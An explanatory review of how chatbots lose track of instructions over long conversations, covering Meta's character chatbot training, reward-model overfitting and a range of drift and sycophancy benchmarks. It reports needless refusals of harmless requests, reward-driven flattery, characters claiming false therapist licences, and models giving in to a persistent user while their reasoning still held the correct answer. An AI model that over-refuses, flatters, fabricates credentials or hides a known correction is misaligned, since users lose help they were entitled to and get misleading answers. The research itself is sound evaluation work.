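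IFEval tests single requests, and Multi-IF, its multi-turn extension, has only three turns per conversation, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). A chatbot could do well on both and still stop playing its character by turn 20.

But IFEval covers nearly all the versions deployed after the launch, and those scores give the authors some support that they don't mention. V11, V13 and V14, which had the largest gains in depth, each scored higher on IFEval than the version before. V12 did worse on both measures. Across the seven versions from V8 to V14, the correlation between the change in IFEval and the change in depth is about 0.64. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the pattern may be chance. A two-point change in IFEval is also only about ten prompts.

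### Training one reply at a time

During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for good replies, Meta used conversations that stopped partway through. The chatbot wrote the next reply, the reward model scored it, and the exercise ended. The researchers chose this method because it avoids simulating the rest of the conversation, and it worked well enough for engagement.

However, it gives a chatbot no direct incentive to avoid replies that follow the rule but make a later violation more likely, because training doesn't penalize those replies for the later violation. For example, a tutoring chatbot could learn to give hints that reveal nearly everything, because the reward would not cover the next turn, when the pupil asks for the rest.

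One of Meta's experiments suggests how a chatbot's early violations of a style rule could lead to more. The researchers wanted fewer emojis, so they removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns, so they cleaned the conversations used in training as well. The rise happened during training rather than within a conversation, but the same copying could make a chatbot repeat its first violation.

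### The failure of V12

Before a launch, Meta calculated a win rate as one of its predictors of success. This was the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's. V12's win rate was 70.7% with the reward model trained on users' conversations, the highest in the programme, but only 43.7% with the one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%.

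Meta's explanation is overfitting. Training had pushed V12 towards replies that one reward model overrated, while the other reward model, trained on different conversations, did not overrate them. The researchers also mention a surge in emojis, but their table of results doesn't show one. Emojis appear in 16.7% of V12's replies in the table, compared with 15.9% of V11's and 27.8% of V1's, though the researchers' chart may use different conversations.

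Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in interactive chats from that period with 60.8% accuracy. On three later batches, up to the end of December, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 51.3%, which is about chance. A team that keeps using an old reward model may soon be optimising for preferences that no longer apply.

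After V12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Two of its best versions exceeded that limit on user traffic, V11 with a win rate of 66.5% and V14 with 68.1%. A second type of reward model, which compares two replies directly, put V14 just under the limit at 64.0% and V12 over it at 66.8%. The gap between the internal and user reward models is a clearer warning sign, at 27 points for V12 compared with 3 for V11 and 11 for V14. Any threshold is still partly a guess, because there was only one failure to learn from.

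Engagement fell with V12, and Meta published no violation rate for that version, so it isn't an example of engagement rising while adherence falls. The A/B test showed that a prediction of engagement had been wrong.

### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-up votes

In a small study, the researchers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or press thumbs-up. These models mostly agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices. Meta still judged them unsuitable as direct training targets, because each relied on clues that had little to do with the quality of a reply.

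A friendly ending was the most important clue to a thumbs-up. Users tended to press thumbs-up as a conversation closed, when "thank you" and "have a good night" were common, so the model learned to reward pleasantries. Heart reactions had caused the same problem on Meta's general assistant, which learned to say goodbye too often. Meta's researchers say this bias reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. OpenAI reported that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, but its account doesn't mention endings, so the two problems may have had different causes.

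Users also rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early question that clarified what they wanted, but they did give one to the concrete answer that followed. The thumbs-up model therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions, a bias that would also favour a tutor's finished solutions over its hints.

The ratio of positive to negative votes differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict votes fairly well by recognising the activity, without evaluating the reply. The model also relied too much on how happy the user had seemed in earlier turns. Such a model may give a high score to a reply that breaks a rule because the user was already in a good mood.

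Meta used these predictions only as extra scores when it ranked several drafted replies and selected the best as training examples. It did not train the chatbot directly against them. The programme's good results therefore come from a team that deliberately limited how much users' reactions could shape the model, and they are weak evidence of what would happen without those limits.

### Refusals, languages and false credentials

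Violations reached their low of 5.8% in V8, but the chatbot still refused harmless requests in 21.5% of replies on a separate internal test. Refusing an appropriate subject counts as a violation, so the tests overlap in principle, but they used different conversations. A test that checked only tone and personality would have missed these refusals.

The table of results shows that false refusals rose from 17.0% in V4 to 29.0% in V5, though elsewhere Meta puts the peak above 30%. Safety training had made the chatbot too cautious, and Meta corrected this in later versions. On user traffic, the table shows that false refusals fell from 48.8% in V9 to 14.9% in V14, then rose to 20.4% in V15, whereas the text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, though the two sets of figures may come from different test conversations.

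The V5 problem showed up in a dedicated refusal metric, not in engagement data, since Meta reports no A/B test for that version. However, fewer needless refusals may have contributed to the later engagement gains, in which case those gains would partly reflect a real improvement.

Live conversations also showed that the chatbot often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, a fault that could easily go unnoticed in a test of character instructions. Meta built training examples from these failures and reduced the error rate from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test.

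Staying in character can also break a different rule. In April 2025, as the programme was ending, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described AI Studio characters that invented licence numbers, practices and qualifications when a user asked for their credentials. A fictional therapist that claims a licence may be faithful to its description, so a judge that checks replies only against that description could pass it. Meta's table of results has no rate for breaches of safety policy, so it can't show how common such replies were.

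The Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) asked US regulators to act against chatbots that impersonate mental health professionals. According to 404 Media, one AI Studio character claimed to be licensed even though its creator had told it not to. This clearly broke a standing rule, but a single case doesn't show how often characters do so. Meta then added a scripted reply in which characters deny being licensed therapists. Characters unrelated to therapy also began giving this reply whenever a user used the phrase "licensed therapist".

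## Simulated long conversations that score a rule turn by turn

Meta's published violation rates don't show whether its characters break rules more often at turn 30 than at turn 3. Researchers usually study that question with simulated conversations, in which they can set a rule, continue for as long as they like and score the replies at every turn. In most of these tests, the user doesn't object to the rule. The user states it once or never sees it, then asks about other things, so an objection to the rule can't explain any drop in adherence. The tests don't measure engagement, because a simulated user doesn't get bored or choose whether to return.

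### Two chatbots in conversation

Li and colleagues tested instruction drift in 2024 by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant, each with its own system prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember, then ran an eight-round conversation for each of 200 random pairs of prompts. Some of the prepared questions that tested a rule made it harder to follow (a bot told to always be joyful was asked to describe its most disappointing experience), while others were neutral.

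The main model, LLaMA2-chat-70B, followed its prompt less and less over the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 drifted as well. LLaMA2 also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt. For instance, an assistant told to speak French might start to sound joyful because its partner did. Li and colleagues repeated the test with no prompt for the simulated user and concluded that the partner's instructions hadn't caused the drift.

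Their own explanation concerns attention. A transformer, the type of network behind these chatbots, produces each new token by combining information from the earlier ones, and it gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model writes token $t$, and the system prompt takes up the first $s$ tokens, the prompt's share of attention is

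$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_{t,i}.$$

With equal weights, the share would be $s/t$ and would shrink slightly with every token. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found instead that the share stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They proved that, in a simplified transformer, the model's own words keep its internal representations within a region defined by the prompt, while a user's words can enlarge that region. This would explain both the flat stretches and the drops.

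As they acknowledge, these measurements show only that attention and adherence fall together. A stronger test is to raise the attention, which their method, split-softmax, does by changing the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B more stable but somewhat less accurate on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation. The experiment doesn't settle whether lost attention had weakened the instruction, because extra attention would probably strengthen it either way.

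### Fifty turns with SEQUOR

Eight rounds is a short conversation, and both of those models are now old. SEQUOR uses longer conversations and rules that real users had given to chatbots. Canaverde and colleagues used a language model to extract the rules from the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept a rule only if it suited most tasks, models seldom followed it by default, and three LLM judges mostly agreed on whether a reply had followed it. That left 1,446 rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns."

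The test uses 200 generated users with 50 questions each. The questions are fixed before the conversation starts, so the user never reacts to a reply or complains about a broken rule. Five regimes introduce the rules in different ways, and two of them run at intervals of both five and ten turns, which makes seven conditions and 1,400 conversations in all. The test covers ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and scores their adherence at each turn.

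| Regime | How the rules arrive | Average fall, turn 1 to turn 50 | Best model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One rule at turn 1 | 26% | 11–12% |
| Tuples | Three rules at turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| Add | One rule at turn 1, then more, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Replace | A new rule replaces the old one at each interval | – | up to 12% |
| Everything | A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

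The falls of 11%, 40% and 9% in the abstract are those of the best model, Gemini. The averages across models are much larger, but they give a model with 4 billion parameters the same weight as one with 235 billion, so they describe a typical model on the researchers' list rather than a typical conversation with a commercial chatbot. The figures are probably percentage points.

The larger falls with three rules could occur even if models lost each rule no faster. Suppose adherence to a single rule drops from 90% to 64%, a fall of 26 points. If a model kept or broke each of three such rules independently, its chance of keeping all three would drop from 73% to 26%, a fall of 47 points. The measured fall was 38. The Add regime compares one rule at turn 1 with three at turn 50, so the same arithmetic gives a drop from 90% to 26%, or 64 points, against a measured 63. The 90% starting figure is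 only illustrative, but much of the measured 63-point fall clearly reflects a harder task at turn 50 than at turn 1.

Adding rules gradually does seem to worsen performance in itself. After the third rule was added, models did worse than they did at the same turn when they had all three rules from the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new one. Alternatively, models may copy the ten or twenty earlier replies in the conversation, which were written without the third rule.

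Replacing a rule, by contrast, returned average accuracy to its turn-1 level each time, even at turn 41, so length alone can't explain the decline. The new rule's recency apparently outweighs the forty earlier replies that didn't follow it. After each replacement, though, accuracy often fell faster than it had after turn 1, so those older replies may start to matter once the rule is no longer recent. The recoveries also suggest that restating a rule should help, although SEQUOR doesn't test reminders.

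SEQUOR doesn't penalise relapse, in which a model keeps following a withdrawn rule. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) measured that error in coding tasks where users asked for several extra helper functions and then withdrew one of the requests. The small model Qwen3-8B still added the unwanted function in 1.1% of cases with two requests and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models hardly ever made the mistake. Giving the small model a compiled list of the rules still in force cut the error by about 19 points more than checking its answers and making it retry.

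Part of SEQUOR's decline could occur because the test drops the oldest turns when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, which would remove a rule given in turn 1. Dropped turns can't explain the 27% fall in the Everything regime, where every rule in force was given within the previous 15 turns.

When adherence falls during a conversation, long conversations contain more violations than the earlier calculations implied, because those assumed a constant violation rate. If adherence drops in a straight line from 90% at turn 1 to 64% at turn 50, a ten-turn conversation contains 1.2 violations on average and a twenty-turn conversation contains 3.0. A company that lengthened its conversations from ten turns to twenty would therefore have about 2.4 times as many violations in each.

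### What judge error does to the numbers

SEQUOR uses an LLM judge, GPT-oss-120B, to score every reply. To test the judge's accuracy, Canaverde and colleagues had two other models write answers that deliberately followed or broke a rule. The judge wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant answers and caught 98.8% of the violations.

Those error rates sound tolerable, but they matter a great deal when violations are rare. Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $f$ the share of compliant replies that the judge fails and $s$ the share of violations that it catches. The observed violation rate is

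$$o = s\,v + f\,(1-v).$$

If a model breaks the rule in 2% of replies, the judge catches nearly all of those and also fails 11.5% of the other 98%. The observed rate is $0.988 \times 0.02 + 0.115 \times 0.98$, or about 13%. Nearly six in every seven reported violations are false alarms. Solving for $v$ gives the correction:

$$v = \frac{o-f}{s-f} = \frac{o-0.115}{0.873}.$$

An observed rate of 13.2% corrects to 2%, and one of 30% corrects to 21%. An observed rate below 11.5% corrects to a negative rate, which would mean that the judge makes fewer false alarms in the conversations than it made in the check.

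The correction is itself uncertain. The 11.5% comes from about 1,000 answers and has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so an observed 13.2% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 4%. The researchers also inspected only some of the answers that were supposed to be compliant. If others had broken the rule, the judge was right to fail them, and its real error rate is lower than 11.5%.

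Judge error distorts the level of adherence more than its trend. The judge scores one reply against one rule at a time, without the rest of the conversation, so there is no obvious reason for it to make more mistakes at turn 50 than at turn 1. If its error rates stay constant, the observed change is 0.873 times the true change, so an observed fall of 26 points means a true fall of about 30. The decline is probably real and slightly larger than reported, even though the raw scores understate how often models follow single rules.

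On three rules, a flawless model would score only about 69% ($0.885^3$) if the judge's false alarms were independent across rules, and higher if the judge consistently misread a few particular rules. Either way, a score below 60% on three rules, such as Gemini's at turn 50, does not imply a 40% failure rate.

Scores also depend on the judge. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judges score identical replies in *ComplexIF*, a test of conversations with up to ten turns. Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. The researchers recommend checking format rules with code, which gives the same verdict every time, and relying on an LLM judge more for rankings than for absolute scores.

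### Does drift level off?

SEQUOR's curves mostly point downwards, but Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders can lower it. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next words, $q_t$, differ from those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, when both models read the same conversation:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t).$$

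This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The researchers tested three open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 families. In one task, the model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules on format, length and tone, while the user asked for conflicting changes such as a more conversational style. In another, the model played a customer in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated within a band and didn't keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's ratings by 16% to 27%.

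To show that something pulls the models back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t.$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and $-a/b$ is the estimated resting level, where the change is zero. But independent random numbers around a fixed average also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high number tends to precede a lower one. The fitted slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, which is consistent with the divergence staying bounded but isn't good evidence of a restoring force. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44. Taken literally, a deviation from the estimated resting level would switch sign and grow by 44% at every turn. Reminders also didn't always lower the estimated resting level, which rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter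 Llama.

The divergence between GPT-4.1 and the model under test also doesn't measure adherence. It would be zero if both abandoned a rule in the same way, and it could be large if the model under test kept the rule but worded its replies differently. The judge's ratings are closer to what an operator cares about, and they do support using reminders.

In the later paper *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a pupil with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 14 messages from each side. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated how strongly the pupil showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and had not levelled off when the conversations ended.

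Repeating the full character description slowed the later part of the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. When prompts followed a fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady during stretches with a prompt and fell by about five points during stretches without one. Each prompt stayed in the model's input for only one reply, so the effect might last longer if the reminder remained in the conversation. Prompting only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than following the schedule.

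The most effective intervention cut the decline by 87%. It used a second model to compare the pupil's latest ratings with the first ones and write a short instruction about whichever symptoms had changed. This result needs some caution because the corrections targeted the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success. A score can also fall without the rule being broken. A pupil may start by talking about her trouble concentrating and then move on to something else, and real people with ADHD don't show every symptom in every few messages.

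Leins and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those in *Drift No More?* partly because a shopping or airline conversation keeps bringing the model back to its goal, whereas the friend in their chats never mentioned the assigned character. They didn't test this idea. The disagreement also matters less than it seems, because adherence can't fall below zero, so every decline must flatten eventually. An operator needs to know the level at which it flattens, which could be 95% or 30%.

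### Who wrote the earlier replies?

Some of the conflicting results probably come from a difference in test design. In SEQUOR and the ADHD study, the input at every turn includes the model's own earlier replies, along with any mistakes in them. Other tests use a fixed history, in which the tester supplies the earlier replies and scores only the model's next reply.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed history to test models that hold spoken conversations. Its 452 conversations contain recorded messages from real people, so if a model's first reply differs from the one the speaker heard, the speaker's next message may no longer make sense. A fixed history avoids this and gives every model identical input.

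Gosai and colleagues found no meaningful link between success and the number of turns, which ranged from three to eight. On tasks where the model had to keep following instructions, success held steady or rose as the recordings got longer. They explain that the model could imitate the earlier replies, which reviewers had checked for errors and which already followed the rule. On tasks where the model had to avoid contradicting itself, success fell from 33.3% with up to a minute of user speech to 20.0% with three to five minutes.

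The collection method could have distorted any effect of length. Contributors talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model made the kind of mistake they were looking for, so the long conversations are the ones in which they took longer to provoke a failure.

A simple model shows how much the history can matter. Suppose a chatbot keeps its rule 98% of the time after a reply that kept it, but only 10% of the time after a reply that broke it. When it reads its own replies, adherence follows

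$$A_{t+1} = 0.98\,A_t + 0.10\,(1-A_t).$$

If it starts at 98%, the three designs give these results for the same chatbot:

| Earlier replies | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the tester, all keeping the rule | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Written by the chatbot | 96% | 88% | 83% |
| Supplied by the tester, all breaking the rule | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adherence doesn't decline with a clean fixed history, but with a self-written history it declines and then levels off. An operator who wants to know what users will experience needs the second row, while a researcher who wants to compare models on equal terms has good reason to use the first. The third row would show how well a chatbot recovers from a mistake.

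The numbers in this example are invented, but earlier evidence is consistent with the pattern. Meta's chatbot copied emojis from previous turns, and in the *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark another violation was much more likely after one in the first reply. Some conversations are harder than others, which could explain part of the *EUDAIMONIA* result. A researcher could separate the effect of the earlier violation from that of a harder conversation by inserting a violation into an otherwise identical history and comparing the next replies, but none of the studies in this section does so.

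In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) wrote a test conversation in which they gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts or rules, then sent 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text at every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when they stopped after about 140 turns, as did DeepSeek after 200. The test was small, apparently with one conversation per model. At each turn the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items, so it kept restating them. A model can also remember an instruction without following it. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when the researchers asked for 1,000.

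Performance can still decline over a conversation when the history is fixed. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that must work through a set procedure, such as an insurance claim, while the user interrupts. Each agent replies at a given point in a ready-made conversation, and a judge decides whether that reply or GPT-4o Audio's reply at the same point better advances the procedure. Of 26 configurations, 24 did worse as the conversation went on. On average, the odds of winning fell by about 1.6% per turn for commercial models and 5% for open ones. At those rates, a model that won half of its comparisons at one point would win about 46% of them ten turns later if it were commercial and 37% if it were open.

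Tang and colleagues name GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5 as the two exceptions. They ran GPT Realtime 2 at two reasoning settings, so the count of 24 implies that its score declined at one of them. Since the score is a win rate, it shows only that most models did worse relative to GPT-4o Audio, whose own performance may also have changed with depth.

*IHBench* and *Audio MultiChallenge* may differ because their conversation histories help the agent in different ways. Under a rule such as "answer in rhyme", every earlier reply is an example of what to do next. An agent that has to find its place in a procedure has already finished the earlier steps, and a longer history gives it more to sort through.

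### Results for newer models

*ComplexIF*, published in November 2026, includes Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models it tests. Conversations in its code-checked part have a fixed history and last four to ten turns, with one to three rules introduced along the way. Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of conversation length, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. If fading attention to old instructions were the main problem, models should have broken early rules most often.

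The number of rules mattered far more. With three rules, most models' pass rates fell to about a third of their single-rule level. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every rule in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average across 14 models was 25.1%. These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose demanding rules, such as using each of several keywords a set number of times. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%.

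Claude Opus 4.6 led the other part of the test, which covers rules about things like tone and audience. It also wrote the conversations in that part, and the researchers kept only tasks that it had solved at least once in up to eight attempts, so some of its lead comes from that selection.

Most of the evidence on recent commercial models comes from short conversations with a fixed history and from self-written role-play. Length had no visible effect in the fixed-history conversations but a large effect in the role-play. The main results of the ADHD study average over four models, so they don't show how much GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 drifted individually. None of these studies tests GPT-6 Astra, and none tests a leading model over close to the fifty turns used in SEQUOR.

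Developers have begun to train models for this skill. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes practice conversations in which a model must retain a standing instruction, follow a conditional one only when its condition holds, combine a lasting rule with a request that applies to one turn, and replace an earlier instruction with a new one. The only gain it reports alongside this training is 24.7% on IFBench, a benchmark that tests single requests.

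*DIAL* (2026), a method for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, provides more direct evidence. In a ten-turn test, training on long texts raised its score at turn 10 from 0.75 to at least 1.33. A variant with the same training still stopped following the instruction from turn 2 when the instruction appeared only in the first message, and it scored 0.12 at turn 10. Long-context training can therefore reduce drift, but not with every method.

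### From style rules to safety rules

SEQUOR's rules concern language, style, format and numbers. Canaverde and colleagues removed unsafe rules and left out rules about content, because those were harder to extract and suited fewer conversations. Li and colleagues warn that a chatbot that drifts from its safety instructions would be easier to manipulate, but their prompts tested languages, formats, characters and facts. Applying these results to safety rules is therefore an extrapolation, and it could overestimate or underestimate how well chatbots follow those rules.

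Safety rules may last longer because developers train models to follow them. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb doesn't rely on an instruction in the system prompt, so fading attention to that instruction affects it less. SEQUOR's filter removed rules that models tend to follow anyway, leaving the ones they are most likely to break.

They may also be more fragile, because many of them apply only occasionally. A rule about short answers applies to every reply, so each reply that follows it adds another example to the conversation. But a rule against recommending drug doses may not come up until turn 40, and by then the conversation contains no examples of a correct refusal. Gosai and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse on instructions that apply only in certain situations than on instructions that always apply.

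The algebra tutor's rule has both difficulties. It exists only in the school's system prompt, so training gives it little support, and it matters most when a pupil is close to the answer. SEQUOR's results are a reasonable warning about such a rule, but its percentages don't apply to the tutor. SEQUOR's users also never ask the model to drop a rule, as the pupil did at turn 18.

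## Tests in which the user pushes against the rule

When the pupil begged for the answer at turn 18, she wanted the tutor to drop its rule. Researchers study this kind of pressure with simulated users who keep disagreeing or pleading. In most of their tests, the model starts from a correct answer or a sound judgement, and instead of a rule like the tutor's, it has to follow the general policy of not abandoning either one just to please the user.

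### Five turns of disagreement

The benchmark by Hong and colleagues contains 500 five-turn conversations in three settings. In 100 debates, the researchers told the model to defend an assigned position throughout, which is the setting closest to a rule in a system prompt. In another 200 conversations, the user asked for advice that rested on an unstated stereotype, then defended the stereotype with personal experience, other people's opinions and a news story or study. The last 200 began with a question that took a false belief for granted. The researchers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the user never responded to what the model had said.

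GPT-4o judged whether each reply held the expected position. Turn of Flip should be the first turn at which one doesn't, but some of the published averages are below 1, which is impossible if the count starts at turn 1. They apparently give the number of replies before the first lapse, with 5 for a model that never lapses. In the notation used earlier, the two scores are then

$$\text{ToF} = R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{NoF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=2}^{5}\left|k_{i,t}-k_{i,t-1}\right|.$$

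Turn of Flip is five times the Session Stability Rate in *SysBench*. A model that follows the rule for two turns, breaks it at turn 3 and follows it again at turn 4 scores 2 on both measures.

The 17 models date from 2024 and early 2025. In the debates, o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 turns out of 5, GPT-4o for 4.67 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 4.47. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, averaged 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times per conversation. With the stereotypes, GPT-4o lasted 1.23 turns and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.73. With the false beliefs, the three larger commercial models each lasted about 2.9 turns.

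Models may have done better in the debates because they had an explicit instruction to hold firm. But in the other test, a model that overlooks the stereotype in its first reply scores zero before the user has pushed, so a low score there can reflect inattention as well as yielding. Low scores don't usually reflect ignorance. When the researchers asked models directly about false beliefs they had failed to correct, the models recognised 51% to 75% of them as false.

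### A user who doesn't give up

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran the stereotype and false-belief settings with newer models and a more responsive user. Claude Sonnet 5 played a person who was sure of the mistaken belief and answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies. A conversation ended in "collapse" when the tested model stated the false belief or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice, and partial concessions didn't count.

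In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still maintained this at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, it described agreement as a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

The table gives the share of conversations that had collapsed by each turn, with 100 conversations per model in each setting.

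| Model | False beliefs, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The false-belief figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the first reply already missed the error.

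These percentages are cumulative and can only rise with length, so the collapse rate among conversations that are still intact is more informative. Across the four models, 42% of the false-belief conversations collapsed in the first five turns. Of those that survived, 47% collapsed in the next five, then 23%, 14% and 13% in the later blocks. A five-turn test would have missed about half of the collapses, but most came within ten turns. The collapse rate could have declined later because the more fragile conversations had already collapsed.

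In most of the collapses, the model seems to retain the facts. Where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning at the moment of collapse on a false belief, they found the correct answer still there in 83% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in half for Claude Sonnet 5. A user who sees only the reply can't tell that the model had the right answer and withheld it.

The form of the pressure mattered as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false beliefs within five turns when the user followed the older benchmark's scripts, and on 50% when the user could adapt. This 30-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the table at turn 5. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises sycophancy benchmarks for fixing the number of turns and the wording of the pushback without testing the effect of changing either.

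It is also unclear whether models have improved since 2025, because the older test counts a failure to correct the false belief, while the newer one counts only replies that assert it. Claude Sonnet 5's result is less certain than the others because the model had three roles in its own test, although a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 replies.

Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and the researchers did not allow their simulated user to be persuaded. A real user who accepted the explanation at turn 3 would never reach turn 12, so the collapse rates describe unusually stubborn people. But stubborn people have long conversations, so someone who argues for 25 turns before the model agrees looks like one of the product's most engaged users in an engagement log.

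### When changing sides is right

Suppose the tutor tells the pupil that her solution is wrong, and she proves it right by substituting it into the equation. The tutor should then accept her solution, but Turn of Flip would count this as a lapse because it measures only whether the tutor's position changed, not why.

*FIGS* tested how much this matters on GPT-5.6 Luna, using 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. The older benchmark's judge and counting method recorded a flip in 25 conversations. The *FIGS* judge found nothing wrong in 14 of those, because the model had revised its view for a good reason. The other 11 had faults unrelated to the change of mind. The *FIGS* judge also failed nine of the 30 conversations without a flip, because the model had accommodated the user all along. Counting flips is more defensible in the debates, where the user never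 offers a reason.

The same paper reran part of SycEval, an earlier benchmark that challenges a model's answers to maths and medical questions. SycEval counts any switch between a correct and an incorrect answer as sycophancy, even a switch to the correct one. As graders, Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 40 of 400 exchanges as sycophantic and GPT-4o marked 93 of the same 400. The researchers examined the 20 of Gemini's 40 that their own judge had cleared. In nine, the model had corrected a real mistake, and in the other 11 it had kept a correct answer that Gemini misread.

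Bhattacharjee and colleagues label the user's claim before they grade the reply. Their labels distinguish valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported and contested claims, with separate categories for religious or value-based claims and for personal experiences that nobody else can check. The grader then records inappropriate agreement only if the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. For example, "Yes, that's right" fails only if the pupil's algebra is wrong. On 299 test replies, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

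The grader also needs to know who set a standing rule. In the rewriting task by Dongre and colleagues, the user's later requests were incompatible with the original limits by turn 8, and all the models adapted to the requests. This was obeying the latest instruction if the user had set the original limits, but a violation if an operator had set them. The study's divergence score would be the same in both cases.

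### Holding firm without going cold

The main test in *FIGS* covers eight models that were current in September 2026. Another language model plays a user with an everyday problem for five turns, adapting to the replies. One user, anxious about a performance review, presses for help justifying manipulated A/B test data. A conversation fails for sycophancy if the model yields without a good reason, weighs the evidence unfairly, flatters the user or obscures an unwelcome conclusion.

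A separate set of 110 scenarios tests whether the model responds properly to what the user has shared. The model fails if it ignores the user's distress, exaggerates it or tries to override the user's decision. The researchers ran both sets with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told the model to put accuracy first.

| Model | Sycophancy failures, ordinary prompt | With accuracy prompt | Failures to acknowledge the user, ordinary prompt | With accuracy prompt |
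|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

The failure rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that version. This selection also puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage in the ranking. About two thirds of the failures with the ordinary prompt were mild enough that the model could have avoided them by removing or repairing a single clause.

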